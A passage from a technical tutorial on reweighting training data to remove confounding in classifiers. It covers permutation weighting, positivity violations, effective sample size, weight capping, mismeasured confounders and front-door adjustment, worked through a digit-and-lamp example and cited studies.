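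The theory also overstates the difficulty, because it concerns estimating densities, while the weights require only p(y|u). The distribution of eight confounders can be very complicated even when the label depends on only one of them in a simple way. For scarce data, Little and Badawy suggest replacing the kernel estimate with a parametric one, which assumes a particular form for the distribution.

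### Predicting the label from the confounder

Estimating p(y|u) is a classification problem with the confounders as inputs. The classifier used here is separate from the one that will recognise digits, and it does not use the pixels. Logistic regression is the simplest choice and needs no bandwidth. It assumes that the log-odds of the label are a weighted sum of the inputs. This is the right form for the dial example, where the log-odds are exactly 2u.

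The classifier's probabilities have to be right as well as its predictions. Suppose one classifier gives every dark image a 5% probability of being a 2 and another gives it 0.1%. Both predict "6" for every dark image and are equally accurate, but the first gives a dark 2 a weight of 20 and the second gives it a weight of 1,000. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 5% of the cases to which it gives a 5% probability have the label. Calibration alone is not enough, because a classifier that gives every image a 50% probability of being a 2 is perfectly calibrated for the 1,000 digits but gives them all equal weight.

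Training the classifier with a strictly proper scoring rule, a loss that only the true probabilities minimise on average, can encourage both accuracy and calibration. *Permutation Weighting* (Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi, 2019) lists the logistic, exponential and quadratic losses as common examples. With limited data, a flexible classifier can still memorise the label of each training example. It then gives that label a probability near 1, and the weights become equal, as they do with a very small bandwidth. The usual remedy is to split the data into several parts, called folds, and predict the labels in each fold with a classifier trained on the others.

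Flexible classifiers did badly at this task in Arbour and colleagues' experiments. In one simulation, four normally distributed confounders influenced a yes-or-no treatment (Y here) and a numerical outcome (X here). The log-odds of treatment were a weighted sum of the confounders. Logistic regression, which has the right form, gave good weights. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, did consistently worse than the other weighting methods. In a second simulation, the researchers gave the methods only distorted versions of the confounders, so logistic regression no longer had the right form. The boosted trees could in principle have adapted to this, but their weights still produced large biases at every sample size. Arbour and colleagues conclude that one should aim directly for balance, where label and confounder are independent in the weighted data, because finding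 the correct model of p(y|u) is very hard.

### Permutation weighting

Their method, permutation weighting, estimates the whole weight p(y) p(u) / p(y,u) at once. It has four steps:

1. Take the real pairs of label and confounder, (yₙ, uₙ).
2. Make a second dataset of the same size by shuffling the labels among the examples. The shares of each label and each confounder value stay the same, but any remaining association between them is due to chance.
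3. Train a classifier to tell shuffled pairs from real ones. Call its estimated probability that a pair is shuffled η(y,u).
4. Give each real example the weight η(yₙ,uₙ) / (1 − η(yₙ,uₙ)).

The last step works because shuffled pairs follow the distribution p(y) p(u) and real pairs follow p(y,u). With equal numbers of both, the correct probability is

η(y,u) = p(y) p(u) / (p(y) p(u) + p(y,u))

and the odds η/(1 − η) equal p(y) p(u) / p(y,u), which is the weight W(y,u). Among the 1,000 digits, there are 25 real dark 2s, and shuffling produces about 250. The probability that a dark 2 comes from the shuffled set is therefore 250/275, or 91%, and the odds are 10, the same weight that counting gives. A bright 2 has odds of 250 to 475, or 0.526.

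A single shuffle will not give exactly 250 dark 2s, so Arbour and colleagues repeat the process and average the weights, using 100 shuffles in their simulations. If the label has only a few values, one can pair every label with every confounder value instead of shuffling. The classifier also has to use the label and confounder in combination. A logistic regression with only separate terms for y and u could not distinguish the shuffled data from the original, because shuffling leaves the distribution of each variable unchanged. It also needs a term for their product.

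The same procedure works for continuous labels, such as the slant of a digit, for which the ordinary weights require two density estimates. It also lets users tune the classifier by its loss on held-out pairs. Arbour and colleagues prove that the bias of the weighted estimate is at most proportional to the square root of the classifier's excess loss, which is its loss minus the lowest possible loss. They also varied the settings of a boosted-tree classifier on a simulated dataset of 2,000 examples. Settings with a lower loss on held-out pairs gave more accurate causal estimates, but the loss on the training pairs showed no such relation.

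In the simulation with distorted confounders, permutation weighting with boosted trees had about 30% less error than balancing propensity scores, an established alternative, at a sample size of 2,000. The gains were smaller with fewer examples. Another simulation used a continuous treatment and confounders from survey data on 2,915 people. There, permutation weighting with boosted trees reduced the error by about 25% compared with no weighting, but with logistic regression as the classifier, the reduction was only half a percent. Every other weighting method in that comparison did worse than no weighting, because the weights reduced bias but made the estimates much more variable. All these tests measured average effects, so they do not show how well a classifier trained with the weights would perform.

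### Weights from concept scores

Enouen and Galhotra (2025) used permutation weighting to train image classifiers in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on concepts that people can understand, such as "hooked beak" or "beach", and then predicts the label from these scores. A user marks the concepts that should not matter, and the model's scores for those concepts serve as the confounder, so nobody has to record the background of each image by hand. Counting and kernel estimates struggle with the many continuous confounders this produces. They used five folds for permutation weighting and averaged over five shuffles.

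One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains 4,795 training images of land and water birds on land and water backgrounds. The true backgrounds are on record, so we can compare the average estimated weights for one user's choices with the weights that counting would give:

| Bird and background | Images | Weight from counts | Average estimated weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land bird on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
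| Land bird on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Water bird on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |
| Water bird on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 0.6 |

The estimated weights weaken the link between bird type and background but are too even to remove it. Before weighting, 95% of the water birds and 5% of the land birds have a water background. The weights from counts would bring both to 26%, while the estimated weights bring them to about 61% and 12%. Part of the difference may come from the concept scores, which capture the background imperfectly, and part from the classifier that separates real from shuffled pairs. The average weight of the 56 water birds on land rose from 5.5 with two folds to 8.3 with ten, which leave more data for training that classifier.

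Even these partial weights helped one model considerably. Enouen and Galhotra measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a model classifies worst. For a model with text-based concepts, it was 26% originally, 33% after removing the marked concepts and retraining without weights, and 56% after retraining with weights. The last figure had a standard deviation of 15 points across six sessions with different users. For a second model, whose concepts are image patches, weighting raised worst-group accuracy only from 72% to 74%, which is well within the variation between sessions.

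## Rare combinations, extreme weights and lost sample size

Even if every estimate of p(y|u) is exactly right, the weights can only change how much each collected example counts. The adjustment formula therefore needs every label to occur at every value of the confounder:

p(y|u) > 0 for every label y and every u with p(u) > 0

This is the overlap condition, which epidemiologists call positivity. Data can meet it and still contain very few examples of some combination, such as the 25 dark 2s among the 1,000 digits. Those examples then carry much of the weight, so the classifier depends on which ones happen to be in the sample. If a combination is missing, no weight becomes extreme, but some or all of the confounding remains.

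### A table with an empty cell

Suppose all 500 of the 2s had gone to the bright station, and the 6s are as before:

| Combination | Images | Probability of this digit at this brightness | Weight per image | Total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bright 2 | 500 | 0.952 | 0.525 | 262.5 |
| Dark 2 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Bright 6 | 25 | 0.048 | 10.5 | 262.5 |
| Dark 6 | 475 | 1 | 0.5 | 237.5 |

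The total is 762.5 instead of 1,000, and the missing 237.5 is the weight that dark 2s would have carried.

Causal bootstrapping hides this shortfall because drawing a fixed number of examples for each label in effect rescales that label's weights. The 2s all have the same weight, so the new dataset contains 500 random draws from the bright 2s, as it would without adjustment. Among the 6s, the bright share rises from 5% to 52.5%. The brightness rule is still right for 74% of the resampled images, and every image with a dark background is still a 6. A program that applies the formula literally would divide zero by zero for the dark 6s when computing weights for the label 2, but one that selects the 2s first would run without error.

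Petersen, Porter and colleagues (2010), in *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*, warn that sparse data can increase bias with or without increasing variance. The pixel near the bottom left is an example of how bias can increase without variance increasing. If someone set every digit to 2, the pixel would be lit in 0.525 × 80% + 0.475 × 40% = 61% of the images. The rescaled weights give about 80%, with a standard error of only 1.8 percentage points, so the estimate looks precise even though it is 19 points too high.

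A cell can be empty by chance or because the combination cannot occur. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* gives the example of people born without a uterus, who cannot have a hysterectomy, so the effect of the operation is undefined for them. If the dim station accepts 2s but none arrived during data collection, a larger sample will eventually include some. If the post never sends 2s there, more data will not help, and we could fill the cell only by making an assumption about how the lamp changes an image.

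### Effective sample size

When a combination is rare but present, the weights do remove the association, at the cost of precision. Suppose N independent measurements each have variance σ². Their weighted average has variance σ² Σw² / (Σw)², while an ordinary average of n measurements has variance σ²/n. The two are equal if n is

N_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

This is the effective sample size. For a label and a confounder that each have two equally common values, let q be the share of examples that follow the main pattern, which is 95% for the digits. The qN common examples have a weight of 0.5/q, and the (1 − q)N rare ones have a weight of 0.5/(1 − q). Then:

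- Σw = N/2 + N/2 = N
- Σw² = N/(4q) + N/(4(1 − q)) = N / (4q(1 − q))
- N_eff = **4q(1 − q)N**

| Share that follows the pattern (q) | Effective sample size | Average copies of a rare example in a resample of size N |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.65 | 91% of N | 1.4 |
| 0.75 | 75% of N | 2 |
| 0.85 | 51% of N | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 19% of N | 10 |
| 0.99 | 4% of N | 50 |

The 1,000 digits therefore give about as much precision as 190 unconfounded ones. The pixel estimate is consistent with this. The weighted estimate that the pixel is lit in 60% of the 2s has a standard error of 5.0 percentage points, about the same as an ordinary average over 95 images. With 500 unconfounded 2s, the standard error would be 2.2 points. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 25 dark 2s, so even unlimited bright 2s would lower the standard error only to 4.9 points.

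The Waterbirds photographs have the same problem. If the weights came from counts, the 56 water birds on land would carry 74% of the weight of all 1,113 water birds, and the effective sample size of the 1,113 images would be about 101.

A continuous confounder can reduce the effective sample size much more than its overall association with the label suggests. In the dial example, where lamp readings centre on +1 for the 2s and −1 for the 6s, the sign of the reading matches the digit in 84% of images. A two-valued confounder that matched the digit equally often would leave an effective sample size of 53% of N. With the exact weights for the dial, the average squared weight is (3 + e⁴)/4 = 14.4, which leaves 7%. Most of that average comes from 2s with readings near −3, four standard deviations below their mean. A sample of 1,000 images will usually contain none of them, so an effective sample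 size calculated from the sample can be far higher than 7%.

### Repeated examples and models that memorise

For a simple classifier with few parameters, ten copies of an image of a dark 2 have the same effect as one copy with ten times the weight. A large neural network can memorise the image instead.

Such a network can get every training digit right either by using brightness and memorising the 50 exceptions, or by using shape and memorising the digits that are too badly written to recognise. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) argues that, when both cues are equally easy to learn, training favours the solution with fewer examples to memorise. If 80 of the 1,000 digits were illegible, that would be the brightness solution, with 50 examples to memorise instead of 80. Resampling barely changes this comparison, because ten copies of an image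 are still one image to memorise.

A related weakness is that weighting the loss has little effect once a network fits all its training examples, because the loss on each is then close to zero and multiplying it by ten changes little. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influenced deep networks early in training, but that this effect faded with further passes through the data if the network could separate the labels. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameter values, restored some of the effect, as did batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton object that there is no clear reason why a particular amount of L2 regularisation should produce the correct weighting. The weights derived from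 the causal graph therefore do not fully determine what a deep network learns.

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this memorisation to a small portion of a network's neurons, and reports high training accuracy but poor test accuracy on the rare combinations. *FairDropout* (2025) finds a similar gap on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is the label and gender is the confounder. Accuracy on the rare training examples is therefore not evidence that a classifier has learned the right feature. Held-out examples are a better test, but they are scarce too. If a fifth of the digits are held out, only about ten of them are exceptions, so one mistake changes the accuracy on the exceptions by about ten percentage points.

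### Capping the weights

Petersen and colleagues describe the usual responses to poor overlap as trading the original question for a different one that the data can answer, and they recommend making this trade systematically. To judge how serious the problem is, they suggest a parametric bootstrap, in which the analyst fits a model to the data, simulates new datasets from it, and checks how well the estimator recovers the answer that the model implies. This is practical for one pixel but much harder for whole images, because it requires modeling the features as well as p(y|u).

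The simplest response is to cap the weights. *A review and evaluation of doubly robust approaches*, which cites the epidemiologists Cole and Hernán on how unstable weighted estimates can be in small and medium samples, gives the rule as a limit on the estimated probability:

max[ε, min(p̂(y|u), 1 − ε)]

With ε = 0.05, all probabilities lie between 0.05 and 0.95. The review notes that this reduces variance but adds a bias that remains however large the sample is. For the 1,000 digits, the trade looks like this:

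| Limit ε | Effective sample size | Bright share of the 2s | Bright share of the 6s | Estimated share of 2s with the pixel lit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 (no change) | 190 | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 392 | 68% | 32% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 756 | 83% | 17% | 73% |
| 0.5 (equal weights) | 1,000 | 95% | 5% | 78% |

A limit of 0.1 doubles the effective sample size but leaves a gap of 36 percentage points between the digits' bright shares. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the amount of data. With 1,000 images, capping raises the typical (root-mean-square) error of the pixel's estimate from 5.0 to 7.9 points. With 200 images, including only five dark 2s, it lowers the error slightly, from 11.1 to 10.4 points.

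Epidemiologists often cap weights at percentiles instead. *Impact of Near‐Positivity Violations on IPTW‐Estimated Marginal Structural Survival Models* compares no truncation with truncation at the 1st and 99th percentiles and at the 5th and 95th, using 1,000 simulated datasets. Truncation made the estimated survival curves less variable but biased them, because the patients with extreme weights were often the rare, informative ones. Percentile limits also work poorly for a confounder with two values. In the digit data, 95% of the weights are 0.526 and 5% are 10. A cap at the 99th percentile changes nothing, and a cap at the 90th makes all the weights equal, which removes the adjustment.

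### Dropping data without overlap

Another option is to drop the confounder values at which one label is missing or very rare. In the table with the empty cell, this means dropping all the dark images. The remaining 500 bright 2s and 25 bright 6s have the same background, so brightness can no longer help tell the digits apart. But the data now support a classifier only for bright images, and it has just 25 6s to learn from. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* makes the general point that restricting a sample changes what it estimates and limits the conclusions to the remaining part of the population.

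With a continuous confounder, the loss can be more moderate. Suppose we keep only the images in the dial example for which both digits have a probability of at least 10%. These have readings between −1.1 and 1.1 and make up about 52% of the total. The largest weight is now 5, and the effective sample size rises from 7% to 35% of the original N, even though we dropped almost half the images. However, the classifier is not trained on any images from the brightest and dimmest settings, so its accuracy there is unknown.

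When several confounders together produce the empty cells, Petersen and colleagues also list adjusting for fewer of them as an option. Ignoring the type of paper, for example, might leave enough examples of both digits under each lamp, but any confounding through paper type would then go uncorrected.

### Choosing weights for a limited sample

Capping requires someone to choose the limit. In *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) instead choose the weights from the data. They observe that the standard weights are correct for an unlimited sample but generally not the best for a limited one.

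They prove this for a linear regression on two groups that have the same slopes but different baselines, a₁ and a₀. One group makes up a share p_train of the training data and p_test of the test data. The standard weights give this group a share p_test of the total weight. The share that minimises the approximate expected error is

p* = (p_test + η p_train) / (1 + η), where η = σ²(d + 1) / (n (a₁ − a₀)² p_train (1 − p_train))

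Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of features and σ² is the variance of the noise. The best share always lies between the training share and the test share. It is closer to the training share when there are many features, few examples or a very small group. For example, suppose a group makes up 5% of 1,000 training examples and half of the test data, the noise variance is 1 and the baselines differ by 1. The group should get 42% of the weight if there are 10 features and 19% if there are 100.

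For classifiers, no such formula is available, so Holstege and colleagues search for the weights:

1. Split the data at random into a training part and a validation part.
2. Train the classifier with the standard weights for each combination of label and confounder.
3. Calculate how a small change in each combination's training weight would change the loss on the validation part. The validation loss keeps the standard weights throughout.
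4. Adjust the training weights to reduce that loss, retrain, and repeat. At the end, keep the weights with the lowest validation loss.

They tried this with five existing methods on three datasets, retraining only the last layer of each network. The measure the search aimed to improve rose significantly, at the 10% level, in 12 of the 15 cases. With ordinary loss weighting, worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs, rose from 82.6% to 85.4% on Waterbirds, from 85.7% to 87.0% on CelebA, and from 72.1% to 76.1% on MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" are a misleading cue.

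The search does not always help. When the researchers combined the search with a method that discards examples from the larger groups, worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 87.6% to 83.3%, although it was optimizing average accuracy in that case. The search also needs rare examples in its validation set. A random validation set of 1,199 Waterbirds images contains only about 14 water birds on land, and these strongly influence the weights. On CelebA, loss weighting benefited most from the search with about 10% of the data and less with 5%, probably because the validation set had become too small.

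### Smoothing the features and collecting more cases

Adding random variation to each sampled image, as Little and Badawy mention, does not make up for a lack of examples. Ten noisy copies of the same dark 2 still show one person's handwriting, so the noise adds no information about how dark 2s vary.

It also biases the classifier. In the earlier example with one ink pixel and one corner pixel, exact weights gave the score 2X1 − X2, in which the lamp has half the influence of the digit. Adding as much independent noise to each pixel as it already contains changes the score to 3X1 − X2, or 3Y + 2U plus noise. The lamp's influence relative to the digit's rises from one half to two thirds, because the corner pixel now indicates the lamp less reliably and the classifier subtracts less of it relative to the ink pixel.

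Collecting more of the rare cases is the only remedy that adds the missing information. With n_c common and n_r rare examples, each split evenly between the labels, and weights that give both kinds half the total, the effective sample size is

4 n_c n_r / (n_c + n_r)

The effective sample size can never exceed four times the number of rare examples. Adding 50 common digits to the 1,000 leaves it at about 190, while adding 50 rare ones raises it to 362.

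New cases can also introduce bias. Collecting them by digit and brightness changes p(y|u), so the analyst has to re-estimate the weights. It can also change p(u), in which case the analyst should estimate p(u) from the original data. The problem is more serious if the new cases come from a different source. For example, if all the extra dark 2s came from a third station with a different scanner, a classifier could learn to recognise the scanner.

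### Party and office in the Canadian Parliament

Data without overlap arose naturally when Landeiro and Culotta (2018), in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift*, predicted Canadian politicians' parties from their floor speeches. Their initial training data came from the 36th Parliament, in which every Liberal was in the governing party and every Conservative was in opposition. The confounder was membership of the governing party, so two of the four cells were empty. Each label had a probability of 1 given the confounder, so back-door weights would have been the same for every speaker and changed nothing. No method could determine from these speeches alone whether a phrase was typical of Liberals or of governing parties.

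Landeiro and Culotta then added speakers from the 39th Parliament, after the change of government, to the training data a few at a time. They retrained the classifiers each time and tested them on other speakers from that later parliament. They compared several methods, but not weighted training:

- **With 5 added speakers,** the best method was subsampling, which discards examples until all four combinations are equally common. It led the other methods by 5 to 15 percentage points.
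- **From 58 added speakers,** their back-door adjustment at prediction time was ahead of subsampling.
- **By the end of the curve, at 191,** back-door adjustment was about one point ahead of subsampling. Ordinary logistic regression had learned much more slowly but had caught up with subsampling.

With only five new speakers, the smaller of the two new cells had at most two people, so the subsampled training set contained at most eight. Training on this set still gave better results than methods that used data from the whole earlier parliament. Landeiro and Culotta conclude that after a sudden and extreme shift, it may be best to discard much of the older data until a modest number of new examples is available.

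Part of that early lead may be unrelated to confounding. Half of the subsampled speakers came from the 39th Parliament, like the test speakers, and probably discussed the same topics, while the other methods were trained almost entirely on older speeches. Subsampling also wastes data when the rare combinations are already present. It would keep only 100 of the 1,000 digits, fewer than the weighted set's effective sample size of 190, and on a collection of film reviews it scored around ten points below Landeiro and Culotta's other methods.

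## When the confounder is missing or recorded with error

All the weights so far depended on a correct value of U for every image. Suppose instead that a clerk notes down the lamp for each of the 1,000 digits and, at random, gets 10% of them wrong. On average, the 500 images of a 2 then look like this:

| Clerk's record | Really bright | Really dark | Total | Weight per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
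| Bright | 427.5 | 2.5 | 430 | 0.58 |
| Dark | 47.5 | 22.5 | 70 | 3.57 |

The weights are calculated from the recorded table, in which 86% of the "bright" images and 14% of the "dark" ones show a 2. Of the 70 images recorded as dark 2s, 68% are bright 2s that the clerk misrecorded. Bright 2s are so common that the tenth of them misrecorded as dark outnumber the 2s that really are dark. After weighting, the 2s that really are bright count for 427.5 × 0.58 + 47.5 × 3.57 = 418 out of 500, or 84%, when they should count for 50%.

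### How the damage grows

Let q be the share of images that follow the main pattern and e the share of wrong records, with both digits and both lamps equally common. The recorded lamp then follows the pattern in a share r = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e of the images. Weighting gives the images recorded as bright and those recorded as dark half of the 2s' total weight each, so the really bright share of the 2s is

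½ [ q(1 − e)/r + qe/(1 − r) ]

| Wrong records (e) | "Dark" 2s that are really bright | Bright share of the 2s after weighting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1% | 16% | 58% |
| 5% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 68% | 84% |
| 20% | 83% | 91% |

These figures are for q = 95%. With a weaker pattern (q = 75%), an error rate of 10% leaves a bright share of 61%, so errors do more harm when the confounding is stronger.

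The usual checks don't detect the problem. The *recorded* lamp is perfectly balanced in the weighted data, and the effective sample size looks better, at 48% of N instead of 19%, because the weights are less extreme. But the pixel near the bottom left is lit in 73% of the weighted 2s and 23% of the weighted 6s, a gap of 50 percentage points, which is much closer to the unadjusted 57 than to the correct 30.

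The direction of the errors matters too. If the clerk misrecorded 10% of the exceptions as ordinary images and made no other errors, the bright share of the 2s would be 49.7%, which is almost perfect.

If we know the error rate, we can recover the correct p(y|u). The number b of really bright 2s satisfies 0.9b + 0.1(500 − b) = 430, so b = 475. But we still don't know which of the 70 images recorded as dark are really dark. We can choose weights for the recorded values that give the right answer on average, but the weight is then 11.2 for a 2 recorded as dark and −0.66 for a 2 recorded as bright. This correction works for averages and weighted losses but not for causal bootstrapping, which would have to draw images with negative probability.

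### An experiment with Twitter users

Landeiro and Culotta tested the effect of such errors in 2018. Their classifier predicted from tweets whether a user lived in New York or Los Angeles, with gender as the confounder. Gender and city were strongly correlated in the training data but only weakly in the test data. They measured F1, a score of at most 1 that combines the share of a classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. With the recorded genders, back-door adjustment raised F1 from 0.78 to 0.82. The gain shrank as they randomly flipped more of the genders, up to 45%.

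Their adjustment adds gender as an input to a logistic regression during training and averages over both genders when predicting, rather than weighting examples. If the recorded genders are wrong, this input predicts the city less well, so the words that men and women use differently keep more of their influence. Statisticians call this weakening of a noisy variable attenuation bias. The experiment therefore supports the general point, but not the particular figures in the table above. Even its error-free run probably contained some errors, since the researchers had inferred gender from first names.

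### Confounders that have to be predicted

Training data often don't include U, but a classifier can predict it. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, trained a preliminary classifier for gender on a separate set of users. Its predictions contain errors, so they tried two corrections before applying their usual adjustment.

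The simpler correction discards users whose gender the preliminary classifier is unsure about. This costs a lot of data: keeping only guesses with at least 90% confidence removed about half of the training set. The second, called correlation matching, keeps everyone:

1. Estimate the variance of the preliminary classifier's errors, Vₑ, by cross-validation on its own training data.
2. Subtract Vₑ from the variance of the guesses to estimate Vᵤ, the variance of the real confounder.
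3. Multiply the correlation between label and guessed confounder by √(1 + Vₑ/Vᵤ) to estimate the real correlation.
4. Go through the guesses in order of confidence and flip those that bring the correlation closer to this estimate. Stop when it no longer improves.

The third step is exact for the clerk's records. The recorded correlation between digit and lamp is 0.72, Vₑ is 0.09 and Vᵤ is 0.16, so the corrected correlation is 0.72 × 1.25 = 0.9, the real value. The fourth step is less certain. If we reached a correlation of 0.9 by flipping 45 of the 70 "dark" 2s at random, and did the same for the 6s, weighting would still leave 82% of the 2s bright. The method has to flip the right images, so it works only if the preliminary classifier's confidence is informative. The order of the flips is also puzzling, because the published steps begin with the most confident guesses, although the stated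 aim is to begin with those most likely to be wrong.

In the experiments, correlation matching worked well as long as the preliminary classifier was decent. When the classifier predicted gender with an F1 of 0.78, correlation matching improved city prediction by 10 to 15 points in the most extreme shifts, close to what adjustment with the recorded genders achieved. Discarding users with uncertain gender predictions improved it by a few points at most. When the F1 for gender fell below about 0.65, correlation matching did worse than using the raw predictions. On a harder task, predicting who smokes, correlation matching and adjustment with the recorded genders both scored about five points below the best method when the correlation did not change between training and test data.

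Reweighting on a confounder guessed from the features also violates the back-door criterion, because the guess is a descendant of the label in the causal graph. Someone who guesses the lamp from the total light in an image will mistake some thickly drawn digits for brightly lit ones. If 2s tend to use more ink than 6s, balancing the guesses across the digits also removes part of the real difference between them. Guessing from a plain corner of the image would avoid this.

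### When only part of the confounding is on record

Suppose that the type of paper is a second confounder, V, which nobody recorded. Cream paper accounts for 95% of the 2s and 5% of the 6s, and among images of the same digit it is unrelated to the lamp. Weighting on the lamp then gives

q(v|y) = Σᵤ p(v|y,u) p(u) = p(v|y)

because p(v|y,u) equals p(v|y). The share of cream paper stays at 95% and 5%, and a classifier that loses brightness as a cue can use the paper instead. If lamp and paper were related within each digit, the weights would change the paper's association with the digit too, by an amount that depends on that relation. In the extreme case where bright images are always on cream paper and dark ones never are, balancing one balances the other.

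Gowda and colleagues simulated data with two confounders, drawn separately for each label, and treated only one as recorded. When they rebalanced the training data on that one alone, performance was more than 24% lower on unconfounded and reversed test sets. They think confounding is usually only partly recorded, and give the example of American health data that include race but not socioeconomic status.

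### Using a mediator instead

One can sometimes do without U altogether. Little and Badawy derived a second set of weights for data that include a mediator Z. The weights require Pearl's front-door criterion:

- Z lies on every directed path from Y to X, so the label affects the features only through Z.
- No back-door path from Y to Z is open, so nothing unrecorded influences both.
- Y blocks every back-door path from Z to X.

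The graph is Y → Z → X, with U influencing Y and X but not Z. Under these conditions, we can work out the effect of the label in two stages. Setting the label to y produces the mediator values p(z|y), because nothing confounds Y and Z. The effect of Z on X is confounded only through Y, so ordinary back-door adjustment for Y gives Σ p(x|y′,z) p(y′), summed over the labels y′. Together,

p(x|do(y)) = Σ_z p(z|y) Σ_y′ p(x|y′,z) p(y′)

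As with the back-door weights, the definition of conditional probability replaces p(x|y′,z) p(y′) with p(x,y′,z) / p(z|y′). Each training example then stands in for p(x,y′,z) with a probability of 1/N, which gives it the weight

wₙ = p(zₙ|y) / (N p(zₙ|yₙ))

U does not appear. For a toy example, let Z record whether the pen stroke closes into a loop at the bottom, and suppose 95% of the 6s and 5% of the 2s have one. To draw images for the label "2", the weights are:

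| Image | Number | Weight × 1,000 | Total weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 without loop | 475 | 1 | 0.475 |
| 2 with loop | 25 | 1 | 0.025 |
| 6 without loop | 25 | 19 | 0.475 |
| 6 with loop | 475 | 0.053 | 0.025 |

Images of 2s, 95% of which are bright, get half of the weight, and images of 6s, 5% of which are bright, get the other half. The new images for the label "2" are therefore 50% bright, even though nobody recorded the lamp.

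But half of the images that now carry the label "2" came from people writing a 6. Labeling them "2" is correct only if a 6 without a loop looks exactly like a 2 without a loop, as the first condition requires. In real handwriting they look different, so the mediator can't be a single yes-or-no feature. It has to include everything about the digit that shows in the pixels.

A mediator that detailed creates the opposite problem, because the two digits then have few mediator values in common. If the loop matched the digit 99% of the time instead of 95%, the effective sample size for one label would fall from 105 to 20. If 2s and 6s shared no mediator values, every 2 would get a weight of 1/N and every 6 would get zero, so the weights would make no adjustment. The front-door weights therefore need a mediator that transmits the label's whole effect on the features but follows the label only loosely,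 a combination that seems rare.

The weights work when the conditions hold. Gowda and colleagues combined chest X-rays from Boston and Stanford, with the hospital as the confounder and a partly collapsed lung as the label. They simulated a mediator that matched the label 95% of the time. Without using the hospital, causal bootstrapping gave an AUC of 0.74 on both the unconfounded and the reversed test set, about the same as when the hospital was recorded. Ordinary training gave 0.59 on the unconfounded set and 0.17 on the reversed set.

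### Mechanism learning

Mao and Little developed the front-door weights into mechanism learning. Extreme weights make causal bootstrapping copy a few examples many times. To address this, their November 2025 version fits a Gaussian mixture model, a sum of several bell-shaped distributions, to the weighted examples for each label. It then draws new feature values from the mixture and trains an ordinary classifier on them.

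On unconfounded test data, the gains over ordinary training were clear, but most of them came from the weights:

| Task | Ordinary training | Causal bootstrapping | Mechanism learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated classes, accuracy | 78.2% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Digits with varying brightness, accuracy | 75.6% | 93.1% | 94.1% |
| Brain scans, F1 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

In the digit task, the simulation made the first front-door condition true, since the mediator rather than the label determined which digit an image showed. The brain-scan row, where the label is the type of bleeding, if any, is much weaker evidence. Its unconfounded test images came from the fitted mixtures, which favours the classifier trained on images from the same source. On real scans, which may be confounded, ordinary training scored 0.94 and mechanism learning 0.92.

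It is also doubtful whether the mediator, the outlined region of bleeding, meets the conditions. Radiologists drew the outlines from the scans, so a scanner that affects the image may also affect the outline. A scan without bleeding should have an empty outline, and no scan with bleeding has one, so any overlap between the two groups would have to come from smoothing in the density estimates. *A Deconfounding Method for Reverse Causal Inference* (2026), a conference abstract on the method, calls a mediator independent of the confounders "the only requirement", but that requirement is hard to meet.

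If an unrecorded variable also influences the mediator, the front-door formula is generally wrong. *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) handles this case with recorded stand-ins for that variable. In its simulations, two such stand-ins depend only on the unrecorded variable and chance.

### What the data allow without U or a mediator

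Labels and features alone usually leave a range of possible answers. Among the 1,000 images in the pixel example, 390 show a 2 with the pixel lit and 110 show a 2 with it unlit. The other 500 show a 6, and we cannot tell from the data how they would have looked had their writers produced a 2. If the pixel would have been lit in none of them, p(lit|do(2)) is 39%, and if it would have been lit in all of them, it is 89%. These are the Manski bounds, named after the economist Charles Manski. For p(lit|do(6)), the bounds are 10.5% and 60.5%. The difference p(lit|do(2)) − p(lit|do(6)) could therefore be anything from −21.5 to +78.5 percentage points, so even its sign is unknown. More images of the same kind would not narrow this range.

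Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation Under Unobserved Confounding*, generate several answers from within such a range instead of choosing one. They train an image generator in which a hidden variable with a few possible values stands for the confounder, and they add a reward for uncertainty about its value. They vary the size of the reward to produce different generators and keep those that fit held-out data well enough. Despite the title, their method does not resample with causal weights.

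In one experiment, a hidden variable influenced both the digit (0 or 1) and the background colour. Setting the digit to 1 should have given a blue background 60% of the time, within bounds of 42% and 88%. Three conventional generators gave 77% to 81%. Four versions of the new generator gave 61%, 56%, 54% and 83%, all within the bounds. The data can't show which is right, and Chen and colleagues do not guarantee that their method covers the whole range. Some of the spread may also reflect a poorer fit, since at some settings the typical error in the joint probabilities of digit and colour rose from under 1 percentage point to about 5.

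Stronger assumptions can narrow the range to a single answer. In *Causal Inference Despite Limited Global Confounding via Mixture Models*, Gordon, Mazaheri and colleagues (2023) treat the data as a mixture of several populations, one for each value of the hidden confounder, and recover the confounder's joint distribution with the recorded variables. *Controlling for discrete unmeasured confounding in nonlinear causal models* (2024) shows that one can detect and correct hidden confounding if the data are a piecewise linear transformation of a Gaussian mixture and the confounding acts through the choice of mixture component. The brightened digits are an easy case of a hidden variable with few values because their backgrounds fall into two distinct groups, whereas a patient's age or income leaves no such groups in an X-ray.

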